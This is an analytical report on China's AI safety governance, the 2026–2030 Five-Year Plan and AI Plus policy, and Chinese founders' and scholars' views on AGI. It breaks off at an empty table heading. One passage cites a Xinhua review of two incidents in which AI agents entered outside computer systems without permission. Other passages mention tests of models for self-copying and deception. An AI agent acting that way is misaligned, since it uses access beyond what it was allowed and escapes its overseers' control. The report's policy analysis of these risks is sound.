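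The association may already be losing its main role. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a Geopolitechs commentary on version 2.0, expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China proposed in 2025, to take over as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's Framework 3.0 names the new organisation as a platform for international work.

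Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, endorsed voluntary safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. At a session the alliance convened in July 2025, the commitments were extended to cover the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on AI agents in February 2026.

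These pledges lack thresholds. The leading American developers have published frontier safety policies in which they state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A company that has published a threshold finds it harder to explain away a bad result. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a template for others to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. A model crosses a red line if, for example, it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework prescribes tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to check for this.

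### What companies and testers do

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in November 2025. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a published safety framework for each of the five Western companies. In its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the entries for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, all read "No safety framework publicly found."

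Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Those commitments required each signatory to publish a safety framework by early 2025. Zhipu missed this deadline, which it had accepted in front of foreign governments.

A company can test its models without publishing a policy. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. It did not disclose the results, so outsiders can't tell whether they led to any changes.

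State testers have concentrated on more immediate problems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and judged two to be high risk. One concern was how often amateurs could use the models to produce complete attack code. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But its published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new list. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies are invited to register for the 2026 assessments.

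National standards show the same gap. In April 2025 the government issued a standard that addresses 31 risks related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, but compliance is only recommended. AI Safety in China reported that year that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks.

Concordia AI runs its own monitoring project. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia earns its income from AI safety, so it has an interest in keeping the subject prominent. But a firm that only wanted to flatter the Chinese authorities would probably not have published these findings.

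Chinese officials can respond quickly to an immediate danger from AI, but they have done nothing comparable about AI and biological weapons. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning on 5 February, and the national cyber emergency team followed in mid-March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's nickname, and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

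### Where the scientists disagree

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015, long before officials took up the subject. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper muddled, because it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AGI human values and then calls this extremely difficult. Huang also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He has since put more emphasis on defence, arguing for stronger shields instead of a blunter spear. He wants the world to invest as much in handling AI's risks as in developing it but doubts that it will, and his own academy produces little safety research.

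Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks that capability and safety should rise at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal line they would form if plotted against each other. His laboratory has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers, but it is less clear that they have found a new way to make AI safe. Zhou presents the laboratory's SafeWork research as a move towards models that are safe by design, but the laboratory trained the main example, SafeWork-R1, much as other developers train theirs.

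Zhang Bo, of Tsinghua University, argues that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, so nobody can make it completely obedient. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks that nobody could explain or rely on. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud.

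Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who has led the government's expert committee on AI governance, have paid more attention to institutions. Both co-authored an article in *Science* in May 2024 on managing extreme AI risks. That September, both signed a statement by an international group of experts that urged governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

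The difference between Zhou and Zhang Bo matters most for policy. If Zhou is right, a government that invests enough in safety need not slow down, which is also the idea behind the official formula of development and security. Zhang Bo's view is that systems become harder to control as they become more capable, so the government would eventually have to choose between the two goals. TC260's frameworks follow Zhou's view, which is also more convenient for a government that wants rapid growth.

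Zhou now has a direct route into policy as well. In March 2026 TC260 made him chair of a new working group on AI safety, with deputies from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for testing information security. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A few days later TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included agent safety, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people, but did not name weapons or loss of control.

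Other influence is harder to trace. Xue's committee made "agile governance" one of its eight principles for AI in 2019, and the phrase is now a heading in Framework 3.0, though the World Economic Forum was using it before the committee did. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his two decades of teaching in China. Yao evidently has the leadership's respect, but the letter doesn't show that Xi took his advice on AI. The statement that Yao and Xue signed came five months before the emergency plan listed AI, but officials had probably been revising the plan for longer.

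Experts also help write the frameworks and explain them to the public. The acknowledgements of version 2.0 list Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, told Chinese readers that this version had brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily, that the framework aimed to protect "the long-term survival of humanity". People who work on these risks have reason to present the text as stronger than it is, but the CAC chose to publish Wang's reading.

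### Diplomacy or concern?

Some good evidence supports the view that all this is a performance for foreigners. TC260 wrote its first framework in order to carry out Xi's 2023 diplomatic proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, and has published every version in both Chinese and English. On 15 September 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. As Yicai reported, the spokesman pointed to Framework 3.0, released the day before, and did not assess the risk. At Davos in 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating, and promised that China would not take part in reckless competition.

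Talk of safety also serves Chinese interests abroad. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, write in English about risks that the two countries share. In one essay, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua asks for cooperation on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and also asks Washington to stop viewing all AI governance through "technological containment". TC260 makes the connection more bluntly by listing foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. By that definition, the United States would have to relax its chip controls to cooperate fully on AI safety.

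But diplomacy does not explain where TC260 releases its frameworks. All three came out at the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. Sheehan and Singer note that in 2025 the government could have released the framework at the UN General Assembly a week later, but instead used the UN meetings to present a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. All three versions came out in September, so the release of Version 3.0 less than two weeks before Xi visited Washington was not necessarily timed for diplomacy. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the release, reproduces a post from the CAC's WeChat account, which is an unlikely channel for addressing foreigners.

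Officials have also warned the Chinese public directly. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, told state television that the "extreme" risk of losing control of AI called for a high degree of vigilance. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("five kinds of AI safety risk") reports her remarks. She treated the spread of biological and genetic know-how as a matter of research ethics and did not mention weapons. A month later Xinhua's *综述丨前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026), a review of the month's AI news, described two incidents in which AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. Both involved American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Discussing these cases does not embarrass any Chinese developer, so the warnings are easier for officials to give than they would be if the models had been DeepSeek's.

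Lee is sceptical for a different reason, arguing that Chinese officials worry mostly about the party's control over information and society. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with hostile forces that use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and his proposed responses included stronger party leadership. A minister responsible for political security would probably start there whatever his colleagues thought, but the same emphasis appears throughout the technical rules. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the group Human Rights in China, cites research finding that China's standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. The China Media Project warns that the party's aims also limit what individual scientists and companies can do about safety.

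The party's interest in political control gives it its own reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer mention in passing the fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. Chinese leaders could be sincere about this danger without sharing Western ideas of what a safe AI system should be allowed to say.

The evidence is weaker on how much officials would give up to prevent severe harm from AI. TC260 writes standards and does not fund research, and public figures on state spending for AI safety are scarce. Its first framework led to a draft plan for standards within four months, but rules on labelling AI-generated content, which the party already cared about, were among the first to take effect. Lee observes that Chinese developers have more to fear from breaching the content rules than from any future threshold for dangerous abilities. In June 2026,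 Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that official concern about severe risks is sincere. TC260 itself notes that users can remove a model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot repair every copy. A government that put preventing catastrophic misuse first would probably stop companies from releasing their strongest models this way. In October 2026, Concordia AI judged that new Chinese export controls on AI did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

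The most likely explanation is that officials are sincerely concerned about these risks but rank them well below growth and political stability. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but made it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. An official could hold that view in good faith. Officials who hold it would raise the priority as the danger comes closer, and the change from version 1.0 to version 3.0 is consistent with that.

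There are a few signs of action that goes beyond pledges. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks in October. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, mentions a Chinese willingness to slow model releases. A company loses users when it delays a release, so a delay is better evidence of concern about risk than a pledge. But these companies are short of chips, which gives them other reasons to release a model in stages.

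China still lacks a binding test for dangerous abilities, a threshold at which a developer must stop, and published results from its leading companies. Xinhua reported in October that OpenAI had cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's own safety standards. If a leading Chinese developer did the same, or if the CAC blocked a model because of its dangerous abilities rather than what it might say, that would be stronger evidence of concern than a fourth edition of the framework.

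## The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 and the AI Plus policy

China's five-year plans bind officials, unlike its AI safety frameworks, which bind no one. The legislature adopted the latest plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. It covers subjects from railways to childcare, and most of its AI content is about using the technology in ordinary industries.

China has used five-year plans since 1953, according to Harris (2026) in *Plenums and Plans in China*. The last chapter of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, describes how the plan is carried out after adoption. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, checks that provincial plans match the national one. Central government money goes first to the tasks and projects in the plan, and those projects get faster permits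 and priority for land. Every region and department reports its progress to the Central Committee. Xi's speeches outrank the plan but don't come with these procedures, so officials read the plan to find out what Beijing will fund.

None of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the share of GDP from the digital economy's core industries, which should grow from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. That indicator is one of twelve classed as "anticipatory", for which the government promises only to create favourable conditions. The other eight, which include grain capacity, forest cover and years of schooling, are binding, which means that Beijing assigns responsibility for meeting them. The plan can still steer a great deal of money towards AI, but provincial governors have no binding AI target to meet.

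### AI Plus and its targets

The numerical targets for AI come from a separate policy, AI Plus. The premier's annual government work report introduced the slogan in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council turned it into a detailed programme for science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The 2026 plan repeats these six headings. According to Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, the policy aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035.

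English-language accounts often describe the target for penetration of devices and agents as a plan to put AI into 90 per cent of the economy, as in the title of Singer (2025), *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*. The actual target is much easier to meet, because a factory worker with an AI assistant on a phone might count towards it even if the factory had not changed. Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, and would look instead at whether output per worker rises.

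The latest official figure comes from the NDRC, which put the penetration of AI in key industries above 80 per cent by late 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The article does not define penetration. The figure also covers industries, whereas the State Council's targets cover devices and agents, so it cannot show that China has met the 2027 target early. Zhu Keli, an economist cited in the article, says many earlier applications never got beyond sample projects. He expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and wants schools and hospitals to go more slowly.

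Singer expected AI Plus to fall short for lack of money. It was modeled on Internet Plus, a mid-2010s policy in which Beijing set the goals and local governments and private investors paid for most of the work. Investors were then starting an average of 238 venture funds a year. But in the second quarter of 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. AI also requires more patient investors than food delivery apps did, since a hospital may spend years fitting a model to its own procedures.

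Other funding has since become available. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Paul Triolo reports that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had already reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had sold shares to the public. This weakens Singer's argument but does not refute it, because companies have to repay bank loans on schedule. Loans therefore suit firms that already have sales better than they suit the long experiments Singer had in mind.

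In March 2026 the head of the NDRC projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. In 2017, before anyone had built a large language model, the State Council had set the same figure for 2030. The two figures may cover different industries, but the match suggests that planners reused the earlier number.

### Chips and "extraordinary measures"

The plan's strongest language on technology is about supplies that China lacks. It calls for 超常规措施 (chao changgui cuoshi), which most English accounts translate as "extraordinary measures" and EUCLERA as "unconventional measures", to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) applies the phrase to AI and quantum technology, but the plan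 covers these in its next section, in milder language. The list is open-ended and AI needs chips, so the difference is one of emphasis. Still, the drafters used their most urgent phrase mainly for goods that foreign governments can withhold, which suggests that their motive was security.

They did not explain what the measures would be. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* cites a clue from an article in Study Times, the newspaper of the party's main training school. The article listed the American and European chips acts as examples of unconventional policy, along with the "massive subsidies" and local-content rules that foreign governments use. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer takes this as permission for officials to move faster and use more tools. She adds that none of the documents from the March meetings explicitly orders a sweeping replacement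 of foreign technology or a huge new subsidy programme.

Some of the tools already exist. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent discount when agencies compare bids, so a Chinese product could cost up to 25 per cent more than a foreign one and still win. Sun adds that energy subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies for chip companies. As with its limits on Nvidia chips, Beijing could be accepting these costs for security or for future profits. Trivium notes that the 2026 work report calls semiconductors a "pillar industry", a term for sectors with large growth potential, so profits are probably at least part of the reason.

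The planners seem more worried about wasting computing power than about how much of it China has. They want national clusters of data centres, a network that sends work to idle machines, and cheaper computing for small firms. Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. Chinese organisations also use shared cloud services less than American ones do (a utilisation rate of about 28 per cent, against 60 per cent in the United States), so many small centres compete for the same scarce chips. She thinks the state can stop chips from sitting idle, though it can do little to speed up chip engineering.

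### What changed from the previous plan

The 2021–2025 plan predated both ChatGPT and the US controls on chip exports to China as a whole. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, in Concordia AI's newsletter (aisafetychina, 2026), says that plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. Chatham House's *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction* (2025) describes the same shift for technology in general, from seeking breakthroughs to expecting companies to put them into large-scale production.

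| Subject | 2021–2025 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | One frontier technology among several | A tool for the whole economy, with a separate AI Plus programme |
| Models | No reference to AGI | General models alongside industry models; "exploring" paths to general AI |
| Chips | A priority within ordinary industrial upgrading | "Extraordinary measures" and a Chinese system of hardware and software |
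| Companies | One call to strengthen their role in innovation | A chapter on it, with more freedom to choose technical approaches |
| AI risk | A brief reference to safety technology | Risk management over a system's whole life; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The plan's passage on risk is longer than before, but its wording on monitoring, warning and emergency response comes almost directly from Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The planners also promise better algorithm registration and security assessments, and rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. The only harms they name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. aisafetychina considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but as a result the plan, which directs budgets, omits dangers covered in the national standards committee's frameworks, such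 as weapons and loss of control. Premier Li Qiang's 2026 work report did call for better AI governance, the first time the annual report had done so.

Many reports measured AI's growing prominence in the plan by counting mentions, but their counts differ. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing for DigiChina, found 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The AI Track's *China Announces Five-Year Plan Focused on AI and High-Tech Growth* also gives 52 but lists 11 for the previous plan, which makes the increase less than fivefold rather than almost ninefold. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* reported more than 50 while delegates were still reviewing a draft. Concordia AI gave a lower figure, promising readers a close look at "all 30 mentions".

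None of them explains how it counted, but different counting methods can reproduce the gap. Searching the English translation for "AI" gives somewhat more than 50 results. About 20 are in a single box on AI Plus, where every heading includes the slogan. Counting each sentence and each of the box's six entries only once lowers the total to the thirties. Concordia probably counted passages in a similar way, while the others counted words.

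The number of AI mentions also depends on the language and version of the plan. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) has 具身智能 ("embodied intelligence") where EUCLERA has "embodied artificial intelligence", so a search for the Chinese term for AI would miss it. The draft also lacks a reference to "physical AI" that appears in the adopted text. All the counts show that AI gets far more attention than in 2021, but they cannot show what the leadership wants from it.

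### "Exploring" general AI

The plan's most discussed passage on AI is a single clause about exploring paths to 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo had mentioned the term briefly in 2023, but Trivium China calls this its first explicit appearance in a major national policy document. EUCLERA's translation sounds more eager than the other English versions because it has "actively exploring", while the others lack the adverb.

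Most specialists read the clause as a hedge. Schaefer thinks Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, notes that the term is in the five-year plan but not in the 2026 work report, so officials apparently see it as a distant goal. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the plan prioritizes broad deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) calls the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 leading language models.

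Other parts of the plan support this reading. The planners want general models and industry models to develop together, with valuable applications driving improvements. They promise only feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that a rapid push towards AGI would probably need, although a shortage of chips could also explain that. When they write about rivalry in AI specifically, they want China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

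The plan's general language about technology is more aggressive. Chorzempa points to its military metaphors and its talk of "fierce international competition", and finds it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. GDN Online, a Gulf news site, reported that China aimed to "dominate" emerging technologies, the same word that American reports wrongly attached to the 2017 plan. The Chinese phrase, 抢占科技发展制高点, literally means seizing the high ground in technological development, but EUCLERA's translators also chose "a dominant position".

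There is good reason not to infer much from the "explore" clause. A public plan sets out what ministries and provinces should promote, and laboratories and the armed forces can have ambitions that it does not describe. Company founders have been far more open about wanting AGI. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. The "explore" clause is about commercial models, so it would be odd to infer the army's view of advanced AI from it.

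The state also already supports work on general AI. *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), from People's Daily Online, reports that People's Daily chose Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, to host a programme on AI Plus in October 2026. The plan's list of frontier research projects also includes, under brain science, a commitment to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统), so Costigan is not quite right that the "explore" clause is as close as the plan comes to AGI. The phrase doesn't contain the word "artificial", so a search for "artificial intelligence" in Chinese or English misses it. The project may be modest, since the rest of the entry is about studying the brain and treating its diseases, but "build" is a firmer commitment than "explore".

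The plan is therefore good evidence that China's economic planners will reward adoption, and much weaker evidence of what its laboratories or generals hope to build. It is still some evidence against a hidden race to AGI, because that would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, and the planners are trying to spread computing power to small firms, hospitals and factories.

### Slow growth, ageing and jobs

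The plan opens with an unusually frank list of domestic problems: weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, a changing population, and property and local government debt. The growth target for 2026 was 4.5 to 5 per cent, after 5 per cent in 2025. NDRC officials said in November 2026 that AI Plus was meant to foster "new drivers of economic growth", according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

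It is less clear that AI can fix the kind of slow growth China has. The planners describe strong supply and weak demand, and AI that makes factories more efficient adds to supply. Their answer is to encourage consumers to buy AI products. Trivium reports that the government added AI-powered devices to its consumer subsidies in 2026, hoping that people would then pay for AI services too. The plan also encourages "companionship-oriented" applications, although the internet regulator had drafted rules to restrain such chatbots three months earlier.

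An ageing population gives the planners a stronger reason to want automation. One of the plan's indicators requires output per worker to grow faster than GDP, which is possible only if the number of workers falls. In 2025 GDP grew by 5 per cent and output per worker by 6.1 per cent, implying about 1 per cent fewer workers. The planners evidently expect this to continue. They want robots in dangerous jobs and in industries that cannot find staff, and AI in care for the elderly.

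China's workforce is shrinking, but that does not help the people whose jobs AI takes first. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports asking roughly a dozen Chinese specialists in AI policy to rank seven risks. Employment ranked sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but official documents also show growing concern about jobs. The 2024 safety framework referred blandly to changing views on employment, while the 2025 version warned of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

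Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan. In the summer of 2024, a taxi company there accused technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods, and the complaint spread across Chinese social media after one of Baidu's driverless taxis hit a pedestrian. One person told Sheehan that drivers had also paralysed the service by ordering cars and cancelling them, but he found no record of this. The episode seems small for such an effect, but it came when young people were struggling to find work and many employees had taken pay cuts, and the party watches closely for anger that might turn into collective action.

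So far the government has responded to AI's threat to jobs mostly by studying it and retraining people. AI Plus calls for assessments of the risk to employment, and a later national standard explains how to do them, but the assessments are not compulsory. The Five-Year Plan adds a survey of AI's effects on jobs, help for people changing occupations and a 5.5 per cent ceiling on urban unemployment, which is another anticipatory indicator. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment, but according to Sheehan it had still not appeared two months later. Generous unemployment benefits are unlikely, since Xi has warned against "welfarism" that breeds idleness.

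The measure most likely to cost companies money is an arbitrator's ruling, publicised by Beijing's labour bureau, that a company could not dismiss a worker merely because AI could now do the job. Chinese law allows dismissal after a major change in objective circumstances, but adopting AI was the company's own choice. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow layoffs and buy time. If other employers have to follow the ruling, they will gain less from the automation that AI Plus encourages, and they will pay some of the cost of keeping workers calm that the state would otherwise pay.

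## What Chinese experts and company founders say about AGI and the race

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called only for officials to "explore" general AI. Two months later, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors at a closed meeting that AGI was the only thing his company was really working on. Several other Chinese founders share the goal, but many scholars think it is a distraction and expect the adoption of AI to decide the contest with America. Foreign analysts disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI.

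### The founders

A transcript of Liang's nearly four-hour meeting spread across the Chinese internet in July 2026. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a digest in a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine (李 and 温, 2026). Bloomberg did not verify the text. Liang evidently meant his remarks only for the people in the room, and Bloomberg's sources said he had suspended a further round of fundraising partly out of frustration that they were online (Fortune, 2026).

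Liang described the progress of AI as a staircase. Models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to work as agents in 2026. He thinks they next need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A model that could do this might reach a "singularity" (奇点), where it can do everything people can do and develops its own successor. Capable robots would come after that. Liang won't work on video or 3D generation because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence, and he treats DeepSeek's chatbot and business services as by-products.

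Computing power is the obstacle. Liang estimated that the largest models in the world use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. Training a model that uses 800 billion would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. He said DeepSeek could not afford that even if it spent its entire 50 billion. He presumably meant yuan, since 50 billion yuan is about the $7 billion DeepSeek was then raising.

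Liang's record suggests that he means what he says about AGI, although founders have an obvious reason to describe grand goals to investors. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview for Chinese readers, he already called AGI probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next. He also told investors that full commercialization was far off, which most investors would not want to hear. According to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026), he led the funding round himself. He therefore depended less on pleasing the other investors. He did reassure them that if the technology stopped improving, selling access to DeepSeek's models might still support a listed company.

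Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at the company's cloud computing conference in Hangzhou in September 2025 that the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty, and that AI would go on to become a superintelligence that surpasses people and improves itself. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes the speech in Chinese and English to show that Wu didn't just mean "general-purpose AI". Wu was addressing customers and shareholders, and Alibaba sells computing power, which self-improving AI would need in enormous quantities. The company is investing tens of billions of dollars in AI, but this doesn't show how firmly Wu believes in superintelligence, because its data centres will also earn money from ordinary customers.

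Yang Zhilin said he named his company Moonshot because reaching AGI was a moonshot. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, told a Chinese podcast that his company existed to find out what AGI is, not just to make money. Both men expect to reach AGI by building larger language models, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy. But Zhang described a more complex plan in an interview just before Zhipu went public, which Qian quotes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. He wants to build a "brain" first and then give it hands and feet, so that it can learn from what happens when it acts in the world.

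A founder can want AGI without believing that the first country to build it wins everything. At an AGI conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown it works, and sometimes do better. Liang told his investors that the AI era might produce many companies worth a trillion, and he wanted DeepSeek to be one of them. He thought anyone who tried to keep all the gains would eventually be cast aside. Chan points out that in Washington, by contrast, the fear that the first country to reach AGI will gain an insurmountable lead became a main argument for the chip controls.

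### Scholars who prefer applications

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, compares American AI companies to Daoists in search of immortality. In *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of an article from his university's September 2025 monthly report, he describes the Americans as waiting for a language model to suddenly gain enlightenment and become a god. He likens Chinese AI to an old craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals. Di expects American enthusiasm to reach "hysteria" between 2026 and 2030, and then the bubble to burst. He advises investors to move into gold, silver and yuan.

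Di wrote in Chinese for readers interested in policy, and he often talks with officials at the planning commission and the foreign and industry ministries, so he probably stands to gain influence. He rejects the race to AGI but still wants China to compete with America. He wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary, and he compares the free release of Chinese models to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. His position is more combative than anything Liang is known to have told his investors.

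His account of Chinese companies is now out of date. He wrote that they depend on paying customers rather than on telling stories to the capital markets. Within a year, Zhipu and MiniMax had sold shares to the public, and DeepSeek had raised $7 billion while telling investors that AGI came before profit. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, who introduced the English translation, suspected that China might have its own AI bubble.

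Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, draws the same contrast more diplomatically for foreign readers. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu 2026), published in English on a website about US–China relations, describes the United States as following a "model-centric" path that concentrates resources on ever stronger models. China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure" path that spreads computing power, data and applications through the economy. Lu considers neither path better. He thinks the American one brings faster breakthroughs but is harder to change if the technology stalls. The Chinese one is more stable, but it takes a lot of coordination, and nobody can plan when its breakthroughs will come.

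Lu says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but the Five-Year Plan adopted three months earlier does use the term, unless he takes it to mean "general-purpose AI". He also misreads a 2016 White House report as the start of Washington's groundwork for AGI. The report put general AI at least decades away and advised that it should have little effect on current policy. Lu appears to read an AGI strategy into American documents, much as Americans do with Chinese ones.

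Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University rejects the idea of an AI race. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao thinks that who is winning matters less than what kind of AI future countries want. One vision treats AI as a strategic asset to guard with export controls, and the other, which Xiao attributes to China, treats it as a public good. The essay, which the university's security centre reposted from China Daily, appeared in English in August, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It is aimed at foreigners, above all in developing countries. Xiao still cares about rank, and opens by observing that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers.

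The nationalist Chinese website Guancha.cn asked Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University, whether American pressure might make Chinese AI stronger (*The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, 2026). Cai replied that it would not do so automatically, and that it could entrench the gap if companies merely duplicated one another's work. Cai noted that Moonshot itself admits its Kimi K3 model is weaker overall than the best closed American models. Cai also rejected the idea that America cares only about technology and China only about applications, saying each country is now working on what it neglected before.

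### The sceptics

Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, collects views from a different set of people. Those in the table below come from this paper, and all of them were speaking or writing in Chinese for audiences in China.

| Speaker | Position | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
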